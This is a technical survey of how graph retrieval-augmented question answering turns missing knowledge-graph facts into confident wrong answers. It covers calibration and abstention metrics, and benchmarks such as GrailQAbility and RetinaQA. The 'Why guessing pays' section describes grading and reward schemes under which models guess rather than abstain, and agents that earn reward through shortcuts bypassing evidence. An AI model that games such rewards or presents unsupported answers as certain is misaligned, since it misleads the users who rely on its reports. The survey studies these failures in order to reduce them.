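# Overconfident Answers from Incomplete Knowledge Graphs in Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering

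## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and unanswerable questions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model. A program first looks up relevant material, then gives it to the model along with the question, and the model writes the answer. In graph RAG, the material comes from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes for entities, such as people, cities and countries, and links for the named relations between them. The graph can supply facts that were missing from the model's training data or have changed since training.

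Every large knowledge graph lacks some facts, and retrieval misses some of the facts it contains. A model that receives incomplete evidence can say that the evidence does not settle the question, but it often gives a definite answer based on related facts or what it learned in training. Readers cannot tell from the wording that the evidence was incomplete. Researchers study this failure by deleting the facts that support an answer and then asking the question. They have tried to fix it with confidence scores, checks on the retrieved facts and special training. It is easy to make a model decline more often, but difficult to make it decline only when the evidence is insufficient.

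### Triples, paths and hops

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France) or (France, currency, euro). *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines the graph as a set of these triples. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so triples join into paths, and each triple on a path counts as one hop.

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains its benchmark with the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" The question names one entity, Paris, and the answer is two hops away (Paris → France → euro). A single lookup is rarely enough to answer a question, as Sun and colleagues note. One of their examples asks for the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees. Its path runs from apple trees through an intermediate record to Washington, and then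 to Olympia.

The more hops a question requires, the more likely it is that a fact on the path is missing. Suppose a graph holds 90% of the facts people ask about, and facts are missing at random. It then contains the triple for a one-hop question 90% of the time. A three-hop question needs three triples, and the graph contains all of them only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), though a second path may lead to the same answer.

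### Where the graphs come from

Much of the research uses two large public graphs, Wikidata and Freebase. Wikidata holds structured data for Wikipedia and its sister projects, while Freebase combines individual contributions with data from existing databases. Researchers often call such graphs curated, because people enter or check much of their data.

An organisation that wants answers from its own manuals or case files has no such graph to download, so a program has to build one. The usual method, which *Clue-RAG* (2025) describes, is to split the documents into chunks, have a language model extract entities and relations from each chunk, and combine the results into a graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that the program must merge different mentions of the same entity, or the graph will be fragmented by near-duplicate nodes. If "France" and "the French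 Republic" are separate nodes, the path from Paris to the euro can be broken even though the graph contains both facts.

Both kinds of graph are incomplete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gaps to incomplete sources, inaccessible documents, extraction software that misses statements, and editors with limited time. Even basic facts can be missing. Freebase lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, according to *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015). That figure is more than ten years old, but standard question sets still use Freebase. *OMNIA* (2026) describes one gap as particularly common in graphs that language models build from text: the graph contains both entities and the relation but lacks the triple connecting them, even though the source document implies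 it.

### From question to answer

Ordinary RAG selects passages similar in meaning to the question, so it can miss a fact connected to the question only through a chain of relations. Graph RAG also follows links outward from the nodes it finds. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main difference between the two. A typical graph RAG system works in four steps.

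1. **Link the question to entities.** The system finds the nodes that the question mentions. In a light version, from *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a language model picks out the names, a search of Wikidata looks up each one, and the system takes the top result. If the top result for "Paris" were the town in Texas, every later step would start from the wrong place.
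2. **Retrieve a subgraph.** Starting from those nodes, the system selects the part of the graph it will show to the model. It may take everything within two hops, or only the shortest paths between certain nodes, or let a language model choose which relation to follow next. Many systems then prune whatever looks irrelevant.
3. **Write the subgraph out as text.** A language model reads text, so the system lists the triples in a table or turns them into sentences by template ("The currency of France is the euro").
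4. **Generate the answer.** The model receives the question together with this text and writes a reply.

The retrieval step involves a gamble, which Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, express as an approximation. Ideally the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* would take in every possible subgraph of the full graph 𝒢. The number of subgraphs can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so systems settle for the one that scores best, *G\**:

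$$p(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) \approx p(a \mid q, G^*)\; p(G^* \mid q, \mathcal{G})$$

The language model determines the first factor on the right, and the retriever determines the second. A triple outside *G\** cannot influence the answer, even if it is in the graph. Parametric memory, meaning whatever the model can recall from training without any retrieved text, still can. Sun and colleagues do not allow their own system to use it, but they describe two comparable systems that let the model rely on memory when retrieval is insufficient.

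In the Paris example, if the retrieved subgraph contains both triples, the evidence supports the answer "euro". If (France, currency, euro) is deleted, the text still contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and it may also list France's neighbours and its former currency. These facts are relevant to the question, but together they do not answer it. Pham and colleagues therefore treat relevance and sufficiency as separate requirements, and the reply they expect for the damaged graph is "Insufficient information".

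"Euro" is still true in the world, and almost any language model will produce it from memory. Even with the intact graph, then, a correct "euro" does not show whether the answer came from the path or from the model's memory. When the graph describes a firm's suppliers or a hospital's patients, the model cannot rely on memory for the correct answer.

### Three ways to lack an answer

In this field, a question is unanswerable when the available evidence does not support an answer, whether or not one exists. The term covers three different situations.

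The fact may be missing from the graph. For example, nobody may have entered the currency of France, or the extraction program may have skipped the sentence that gave it. Better retrieval cannot find a missing fact, so the only fix is to add it.

The fact may also be in the graph without reaching the model. A retriever that collects everything within one hop of Paris returns (Paris, capital of, France) but misses the next triple, which links France to the euro. In this case, a wider or smarter search fixes the problem.

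A question may also have no answer. "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Lyon?" falsely assumes that Lyon is a national capital. A fuller graph or a better search would not help, and a good reply points out the mistake.

A language model that sees only the question and a handful of triples may have little evidence of which of these has happened. In each case the supporting path is absent from those triples, so the model should not present an answer as if the evidence supported it. The system's operator still needs to know which failure occurred, because the repairs differ. The distinction also affects how a test labels its questions. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, call a question answerable if a valid formal query exists for it and returns at least one answer from the graph. They trace unanswerable questions to missing facts,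 missing types or relations, the limited scope of a graph, and false premises. By their definition, a question remains answerable when retrieval fails, because the path is still in the graph, but it would be unanswerable if judged against the retrieved subgraph alone.

### What a missing triple means

The two standard interpretations of a triple missing from a graph are that it is false (the closed-world reading) and that its truth is unknown (the open-world reading).

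Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small graph that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. When asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The "no" is correct, but the graph omits her French citizenship, so a closed-world system would also wrongly answer "no" when asked whether she was a French citizen.

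The closed-world reading suits a company's payroll, where a person who is not on the list does not work there, but it suits Wikidata badly. Most web-scale graphs therefore use the open-world reading. Taken strictly, this reading doesn't permit the answer "no" unless another fact in the graph rules the claim out. In an example from *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a system asked whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu has to answer "maybe". One compromise is to assume that if a graph lists any value for a relation, it lists them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice, though it would also fail for Curie's citizenships.

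Under the closed-world reading, the damaged Paris graph implies that France does not use the euro. Under the open-world reading, it implies only that the question can't be answered from this graph, so "insufficient information" is the right reply and "none" is another wrong answer. A query can also return a result when relevant facts are missing. If one astronomer is absent from a graph, a query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets still returns a name, possibly the wrong one.

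### Abstention, calibration and coverage

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the evidence is insufficient. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum, with a plain "I don't know" at one end and replies that decline but then guess anyway further along. In many experiments, a second language model judges which replies count as abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instructs one such judge to count expressions of ignorance or high uncertainty and replies that point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers without caveats.

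A system can also attach a confidence score to each answer and withhold the low ones. This works only if the scores carry information. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right: of all the days on which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% turn out wet. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

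$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a system gives ten answers. It states a confidence of 0.9 for six of them and gets three right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. It states 0.7 for the other four and gets three right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated system.

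A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that always says "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is 0, but its right and wrong answers get the same score, so no threshold could separate them. ECE also depends on the number of bins. On a set made up only of unanswerable questions, if every answer counts as wrong, accuracy is 0 in every bin and the ECE equals the average confidence, which makes it hardly comparable to an ECE from ordinary questions.

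When a system is allowed to abstain, its risk (the share of its answers that are wrong) depends on its coverage (the share of questions it answers). In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and under 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at equal coverage.

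### When a system counts as safer

A system handles unanswerable questions more safely if it gives fewer wrong answers to them without refusing many more of the questions that the evidence does answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines the two rates needed to measure this. The abstention rate is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. If every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers wrongly is one minus the abstention rate.

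The invented systems below each receive 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions.

| System | Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers | 100 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 |
| Abstains on a coin toss | 50 | 50 |
| Selective | 30 | 10 |
| Cautious | 20 | 45 |

Counting only wrong answers favours a system that always abstains, which makes no errors but is useless. Over-abstention is also inadequate as the only measure, because a system that never abstains gets a perfect score. A system that decides whether to abstain by coin toss halves its wrong answers without distinguishing one question from another, so a fall in errors doesn't prove that a system recognises missing evidence. To show that it does, a system must abstain clearly more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

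The table alone doesn't establish whether the selective or the cautious system is better, because that depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable. Switching from the selective system to the cautious one would prevent 10 wrong answers but withhold replies to 315 more answerable questions. Some of those 315 replies would have been wrong anyway, so the comparison should also include accuracy on the answerable questions. The switch might still be worthwhile in a hospital, but probably not for a general search tool.

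## How a gap in the graph becomes a confident answer

Each step between the source documents and the written answer can pass on its output with no sign that a fact is missing. Researchers have documented the early steps fairly well because they can compare a graph with its source documents. They know much less about the last step, where the model turns incomplete evidence into a definite answer.

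### Facts lost while building the graph

A program that builds a graph from documents has to fit each sentence into triples, and conditions, dates and thresholds that don't fit are left out. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this extraction loss. In one of its examples, a rule allows Bank A to execute high-leverage trades in Region X as long as daily volatility stays below 2.0%. The program may keep only (Bank A, permitted in, Region X). If volatility rises to 3% and someone asks whether the bank may make these trades, the graph supports a plain "yes", which is wrong. A check for a complete path from question to answer would not catch the error, because the path is complete.

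In *Don't Worry About Quality*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked by hand what different language models extracted from the sentences needed to answer 600 multi-hop questions. The models made the same kinds of error in different proportions. Some errors left out information, either a whole triple that linked two others or a detail such as the year Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Others produced a plausible but wrong triple. In one example, a report that did not find a link between a drug and strokes became (Drug A, associated with, increased risk of stroke). Wrong triples make gaps harder to notice because a search can use them in place of the missing correct ones.

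Accuracy depends heavily on which model builds the graph. Ma and colleagues ran HippoRAG2, an existing graph retrieval system, on graphs built by five models. It gave exactly the expected answer to 12.9% of questions in the HotpotQA set with a graph built by the small Qwen-3-1.7B, and to 52.3% with one built by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An organisation with confidential files or a tight budget may have to use a small model.

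Liu and colleagues simulated heavier losses by deleting random nodes and their links, then tested retrieval on 200 HotpotQA questions. With the full graph, a graph retriever called LightRAG placed 67.5% of the supporting evidence among its top five results. After they deleted 40% of the nodes, that share fell to 44.5%. A text retriever working from the untouched documents fell only from 59.0% to 58.0%. Losing parts of the graph damages retrieval, but this test did not record what a language model did with the poorer evidence.

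### How retrieval continues past a gap

A search can also miss facts that the graph contains, because it stops after a set number of hops or because one entity has several nodes. Liu and colleagues describe trading records in which the same company appears as "CFH", "CFH Clearing" and "[GUI] CFH".

Sometimes the search follows the wrong relation. *Mindful-RAG* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) examines about 435 errors by StructGPT, a graph question-answering system that the team ran with GPT-3.5. When asked where Andy Murray started playing tennis, StructGPT chose the relation for place of birth. When asked for Niall Ferguson's wife, it picked Sue Douglas, the first name in the list of spouses, although his current wife was Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The team read a tenth of the logs themselves and used a language model to help sort the rest, but they don't report how many errors were of each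 type. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model by now. Still, the two examples show how a system can answer with a real fact from the graph that doesn't answer the question.

According to Ma and colleagues, a search with a missing triple still returns results because the retriever ranks the triples it can find at each hop and keeps the best ones. If the right triple is absent, another ranks first, and the next hop starts from the wrong entity.

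One of their examples, the question "In which city is the company that designed the iPhone 13's chip based?", can be extended to show this. The graph records that the phone runs on the A15 Bionic chip and that Apple has its headquarters in Cupertino, but it lacks the triple recording that Apple designed the chip. Suppose it also contains (A15 Bionic, manufactured by, TSMC) and (TSMC, headquartered in, Hsinchu). A retriever could then assemble an unbroken chain of true triples from the iPhone to Hsinchu, which is the wrong answer.

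Ranking scores do not reliably reveal this kind of mistake. Ma and colleagues' system converts the scores at each hop into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probability is spread over too many candidates, the system stops following the graph at that point and searches the source text instead. But the probabilities only compare the available candidates with one another, so a wrong candidate gets a probability of 1 and passes this check if it is the only one. A language model judged the hops that passed and found no supported candidate in 4.8% to 17.5% of them, depending on the question set and the model that built the graph.

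Ma and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of triples and details from graphs. The accuracy of competing systems fell, while that of their own stayed nearly level. The decline fits their account of searches that continue past a gap. But they did not count how many wrong answers came from a false chain, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Evidence with no record of the gap

The system next writes the retrieved triples as a list. This format doesn't mark missing triples, so with the damaged Paris graph, nothing in the list shows that the system looked for a currency and failed to find one.

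Some retrieval software returns facts even when none match the question well. The graph database FalkorDB has a toolkit for building graph RAG systems. The toolkit filters out facts that are not similar enough to the question, but it keeps at least three, however low their scores, so that a strict threshold can't empty the list. According to the documentation, even a weak graph therefore produces some context for the model. By default the toolkit does not return a score for each section of that context, so a developer who wants to know how weak the evidence was has to add a separate reranking step.

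A line such as "no currency recorded for France" might solve the problem, but that is a guess about how models would respond. The system would also have to work out which fact it needed, which is difficult when the search has already gone in the wrong direction.

### Prompts that ask for an answer anyway

Many prompts include no instructions for handling missing evidence. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) told their models to return only the answer entities, with no explanation. Their prompt contained no instructions for cases where the triples lacked the answer.

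FalkorDB's default prompt is stricter. It instructs the model to use only the supplied context and to report when that context is insufficient. However, according to the documentation, "Abstention is prompt-level, not enforced." The toolkit attaches no confidence score to the answer and has no threshold for rejecting one, so nothing stops the reply if the model ignores the instruction. A developer who replaces the prompt template also has to restate the rule about using only the context.

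Developers can enforce abstention by retrieving first, checking the scores, and calling the model only if the evidence passes a threshold. That threshold is hard to set because, with the default retrieval method, the reranker scores a whole section of context as one block, so irrelevant material lowers the score of a section that contains a good passage. A threshold tuned on individual passages would therefore make the system abstain too often.

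Other systems have the check built in. Liu and colleagues designed one that tests whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the answer and whether the answer resolves the question. If a test fails, the system rewrites the query, because the same query often retrieves the same bad evidence, and it stops after a few attempts. Without such a procedure, a system may do nothing about a gap even when its model detects one. When asked for the name of the San Francisco newspaper, StructGPT replied "Need More Information", but Agrawal and colleagues found that the program had no way to act on the reply.

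None of this shows how often models ignore an instruction to abstain. Even a model that always follows the instruction could get the Bank A question wrong, because the text it is given appears to contain a full answer.

### Inside the model

The wording of a reply usually doesn't show whether the model took it from a nearby triple or from parametric memory. Li and colleagues looked for signs inside Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They gave it 5,000 one-hop questions about films, each with a list of about 20 triples, and computed two scores.

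The path reliance degree (PRD) measures where the model's attention goes. As a model produces each piece of text, or token, it assigns weights to the tokens before it, and these weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues took the triples on the shortest path between the question's entity and the correct answer. They then compared the attention on the tokens of those triples, *S*, with the attention on everything else, *S̄*:

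$$\mathrm{PRD} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,\,h,\,i}\left(\alpha^{S}_{lhi}-\alpha^{\bar S}_{lhi}\right)$$

Here α is the share of attention, and the mean runs over every layer *l*, every attention head *h* in that layer and every answer token *i*. A score of 1 means all the attention is on the path, and −1 means none of it is.

The semantic alignment score (SAS) measures how closely the answer matches the retrieved facts inside the model. It compares the model's internal vector for each answer token, **h**ₜ, with the vectors **g**ᵢ for the triples on and around the path. It takes the closest match for each token and averages over the *T* tokens of the answer:

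$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{g}_i)$$

Li and colleagues expected hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that the facts do not support, to go with high path reliance and low alignment. In practice they counted an answer as a hallucination if it overlapped too little with the correct one. They split the answers at the median of each score and found these hallucination rates:

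| | High alignment | Low alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High path reliance | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low path reliance | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Poorly aligned answers had more errors whether path reliance was high or low, though only slightly more when it was high. Path reliance had no consistent effect, since high reliance went with more errors among well-aligned answers but about half as many among poorly aligned ones. The high- and low-reliance groups also barely differed in how much attention they gave the path (about 88% and 85%). And for a one-hop question, the shortest path is normally the triple that contains the answer, so a model that concentrates on it may simply be using the correct fact. The evidence that salient paths mislead models is therefore weak.

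Li and colleagues trained a detector on these scores, but much of its performance came from surface features of the reply, such as its length and the number of commas. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. The full detector reached 0.83 on Llama-2-7B and 0.85 on Qwen2.5-7B, while the best competing method on each model reached 0.69 and 0.50. With only the two internal scores, the detector reached 0.66 and 0.67. On Llama-2-7B, the full detector caught 52% of hallucinations, and 56% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations.

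This experiment can't show what happens when a fact is missing, because the needed triple was always in the text. It does show that models make mistakes even with complete evidence. Measuring path reliance also requires the correct answer, which a working system doesn't have.

A model's memory can hide a gap in the graph, but poor evidence from the graph can also displace a correct memory. In *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared graph RAG with the same kind of model answering alone, and found that the model did better alone in 16.89% of cases. They attribute this to irrelevant or misleading paths overriding what the model already knew. Their comparison did not isolate questions with a missing fact, so it can't show which effect is more common when the graph lacks a fact.

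### Why guessing pays

Incomplete evidence doesn't by itself explain why a model answers when it could decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models encourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

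$$\begin{aligned}\text{answer:}\quad & p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p\\ \text{abstain:}\quad & 0\end{aligned}$$

When answers are graded only as right or wrong and abstaining earns no credit, a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Developers select and tune models by such scores, so over time they favour models that guess.

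Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

Stating the penalty helps only up to a point. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

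The argument also applies to graph question answering, because the calculation is the same whether or not a model has retrieved evidence. Kalai and colleagues note that, for retrieval in general, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to find the answer.

Some graph systems are trained with rewards that encourage guessing. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a question, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) describes a reward for correct answers in the expected format, used for both graph and text retrieval. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a score for the answer with a bonus for retrieving enough of the relevant facts. An agent that retrieves well and then abstains can earn the bonus, but if it guessed instead,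 it would earn the same bonus and might also score on the answer.

A common training method can push an agent to guess rather than abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes how the method samples several attempts at the same question and compares their rewards. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts: one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one abstention. The lucky guess earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 1/8. Training then reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer.

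Rewarding only the answer also means that an agent can earn full reward through a shortcut that bypasses the evidence, as *PathRouter* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. *PathRouter* changed the training to account for whether the agent had retrieved the right path. Compared with a strong baseline, answer F1 (overlap with the correct answer) rose by an average of 3.1 points for 3-billion-parameter models and 4.9 points for 7-billion-parameter models.

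These incentives explain a general tendency to answer, but they don't predict which wrong answer a model will give or prove that a particular error came from training. Many graph RAG systems use an off-the-shelf model with no training on graphs, so the incentive can only come from the model's general training.

Penalties for wrong answers also don't discourage answers that a model is sure of from memory but the graph doesn't support. If someone deletes the triple for France's currency, a model can still be 99% sure of "euro". That is above even a threshold of 0.9, so answering remains the best choice if the grader accepts "euro" as correct. To discourage such answers, the grader has to count "euro" as wrong once the triple is gone.

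## Question sets made unanswerable by deleting parts of a knowledge base

A grader needs to know which questions each deletion affects to mark "euro" as wrong after the triple for France's currency is deleted. Patidar and colleagues built GrailQAbility, the first benchmark that records this. They took questions that a knowledge graph (usually called a knowledge base in this research) could answer, deleted parts of the graph, and worked out which questions had lost their answers and why.

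The systems tested were semantic parsers, which work differently from graph RAG. A semantic parser translates the question into a formal query, which a database runs on the graph. The answer comes from the database, so the parser cannot supply "euro" from its training. It can still give a wrong answer if it writes a query that retrieves something else.

### How the deletions work

GrailQA is a set of 64,331 questions about Freebase. Every question has an answer in the graph and comes with a correct formal query. Patidar and colleagues started with this set and changed the queries to return the full path to each answer as well as the answer, so that they could look up which questions depended on any given part of the graph.

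They deleted entity types first (such as "country"), then relations (such as "currency"), then entities (such as France), then single facts. Types and relations make up the schema, which is the vocabulary available for writing queries, while entities and facts are the data. The order matters because deleting a type also removes the relations defined on it and any entity that has no other type, and deleting a relation or an entity removes every fact that contains it.

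A question with several answers stayed answerable until deletions had broken the paths to all of them. Before that, only the answers with broken paths were removed from its list. Deletion continued until each of the four kinds of deletion had made about 8.25% of the questions unanswerable, or 33% in total.

Each unanswerable question has one of two labels. "No knowledge" means that nobody can write a valid query for it, because the graph no longer has the necessary vocabulary or the entity that the question names. "No answer" means that the query is still valid but returns nothing. The Paris question from earlier, "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?", can end up with either label:

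| Deleted element | What happens to the query | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fact (France, currency, euro) | It still runs, but the last hop is gone and it returns nothing | No answer |
| The entity France | It still runs, because it never mentions France, but both hops are gone | No answer |
| The entity Paris | It has no starting point | No knowledge |
| The relation "currency" | It has no way to ask for a currency, for France or any other country | No knowledge |
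| The type "country" | It loses the relations defined on countries, including "currency" | No knowledge |

In all five cases the correct reply contains no answer, but the repairs differ. An editor can repair the first deletion by adding one triple, while the fourth requires adding a relation to the schema and then filling it in for every country.

The finished set has 50,507 questions:

| Split | Answerable | No knowledge | No answer |
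| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 23,933 | 7,110 | 4,240 |
| Validation | 3,399 | 1,064 | 595 |
| Test | 6,808 | 2,162 | 1,196 |

Among the unanswerable validation and test questions, 47% lack only elements that were also missing from unanswerable training questions. The other 53%, which Patidar and colleagues call zero-shot, lack at least one element that no such training question involved.

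### How the first three parsers did

Patidar and colleagues tested RnG-KBQA, ReTraCk and TIARA, three of the best parsers of 2021 and 2022. They trained the parsers as usual, on answerable questions only. They then added the unanswerable questions to the training data and set a threshold so that a parser declined to answer when its score for the query or for the entity match was too low.

On an unanswerable question, the strict score gives credit only for returning no answer, so 100 minus the score is the percentage of these questions that a parser answered wrongly. The table shows this percentage next to F1 on the answerable questions. The last column shows how often the parser got an unanswerable question right for the right reason, by writing the correct query if one existed and reporting "no knowledge" if none did.

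| Parser | Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | F1 on answerable questions | Right query or label on unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RnG-KBQA, normal | 59.9% | 78.1 | 5.7% |
| RnG-KBQA, adapted | 10.2% | 70.8 | 67.2% |
| ReTraCk, normal | 32.8% | 66.9 | 27.1% |
| ReTraCk, adapted | 14.9% | 61.1 | 55.5% |
| TIARA, normal | 41.0% | 82.8 | 9.0% |
| TIARA, adapted | 8.7% | 76.0 | 69.8% |

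The two changes together removed most of the wrong answers but lowered each parser's F1 on answerable questions by 6 to 7 points, because the parsers declined some questions they should have answered. Most of TIARA's improvement came from the new training data. With that data alone, TIARA answered 13.2% of the unanswerable questions wrongly and had an F1 of 81.0 on the answerable ones. Adding the threshold prevented another 4.5 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions but lowered F1 by 5 points on answerable questions, which are twice as common in the test. TIARA's overall F1 was slightly higher without the threshold (82.9 against 81.1).

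Many wrong answers came from parsers replacing a deleted relation with a similar one. One question asked which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League, and it had seven answers in the original graph. With the league system relation deleted, a parser used the relation for a league's sport and returned 152 leagues. Another question asked which power plug standard can handle more than 50 Hz. With the frequency relation deleted, ReTraCk used rated voltage instead. RnG-KBQA sometimes made up a relation that had never existed.

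ReTraCk does relatively well under normal training because it returns nothing when its query fails. RnG-KBQA falls back on its top-ranked path or on the most similar training example, which makes sense only if every question has an answer. Some designers still make that assumption. *KG2Code* (2026) lists unanswered questions as a weakness of competing systems and describes a language-model system that merges answers from different sources to leave fewer questions unanswered.

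### Right answers for the wrong reason

Even the adapted parsers often declined to answer for the wrong reason, most often when the graph lacked a fact or an entity that the question doesn't name. These questions still have a correct query, which a parser should write and run before finding no answer. When a single fact was missing, ReTraCk returned no answer to 76.4% of the questions but wrote the correct query for only 10.8%. The figures were 86.0% and 32.5% for RnG-KBQA, and 92.6% and 53.4% for TIARA.

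In many of these cases the parser reported that no query was possible. ReTraCk builds queries only along paths that exist in the graph, so it can't build a query when the path it needs is broken. RnG-KBQA also depends on retrieved paths, and it had learned to output "no knowledge" when it didn't find a familiar one.

The person asking gets the right reply either way, but a parser that reports a missing relation when the graph lacks only one triple leads the graph's maintainer to fix the wrong thing. A correct abstention is also partly luck when it comes from a wrong query that returns nothing, since the same query could return a wrong answer after the next update to the graph. The abstention rates therefore make these parsers look somewhat more reliable than they are.

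### RetinaQA

*RetinaQA* (Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam, 2024) presents a parser designed for this problem. It produces candidate queries in two ways. The first follows paths of up to two hops from the entities in the question and turns them into queries, as earlier parsers did. The second relies on the schema and does not use the facts in the graph. A small language model writes a sketch, which is a query with blanks for the entities, types and relations. A separate component picks the ten most relevant relations and types of each kind from the schema, and the system fills the blanks in every combination the schema allows.

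Suppose the triple (France, currency, euro) has been deleted from the knowledge base. A search that follows paths from Paris reaches France and stops. A system can still fill the query sketch "the *something* of the country whose capital is Paris" with "currency", because that relation remains in the schema. The query returns nothing, so the system reports "no answer".

If the relation "currency" is also deleted, every candidate query looks up the wrong thing, perhaps France's official language. The final step is meant to catch this by using a scoring model to compare each complete query with the question. If even the best score is below a threshold, the system reports "no knowledge". Faldu and colleagues scored complete queries because they expected these scores to be better calibrated than those of a model that generates a query word by word.

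They compared RetinaQA with RnG-KBQA, TIARA and Pangu, a 2023 parser that extends a query one step at a time along existing paths. All four were trained on both kinds of question and used a threshold:

| Parser | Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | F1 on answerable questions | Right query or label on unanswerable questions | Right query when a fact is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
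| RnG-KBQA | 10.2% | 70.8 | 67.2% | 32.5% |
| TIARA | 8.8% | 69.9 | 66.7% | 52.9% |
| Pangu | 19.7% | 75.2 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| RetinaQA | 7.6% | 77.9 | 82.1% | 76.1% |

RetinaQA's main advantage is in finding the right reason. It gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than TIARA. On answerable questions, it leads TIARA's original score of 76.0 by only about 2 points. The lead is larger in this comparison because TIARA scored lower than it did originally. Faldu and colleagues gave every parser the same component for matching names to entities, which may partly explain TIARA's lower score.

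The sketches explain most of the result for missing facts. With sketches, the correct query was among the candidates for 77% of questions with missing data, compared with 12% without them. Following paths added almost nothing for these questions, but it helped with answerable questions about relations the parser had not seen in training.

The error analysis also counts over-abstention directly, which is rare. The threshold made RetinaQA decline 637 of the 6,808 answerable test questions, or 9.4%. Yet F1 on answerable questions fell only from 81.0 to 77.9, so many of the withheld answers would probably have been wrong. The threshold also cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 35.0% to 7.6%, which makes it worthwhile for most purposes.

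RetinaQA also did well when trained without any unanswerable questions. It answered 13.0% of unanswerable questions wrongly and scored 77.7 on the answerable ones. It still needed a threshold, which Faldu and colleagues tuned on a validation set that contains unanswerable questions. An organisation with no such examples would have to set the threshold some other way.

### Language models on the same questions

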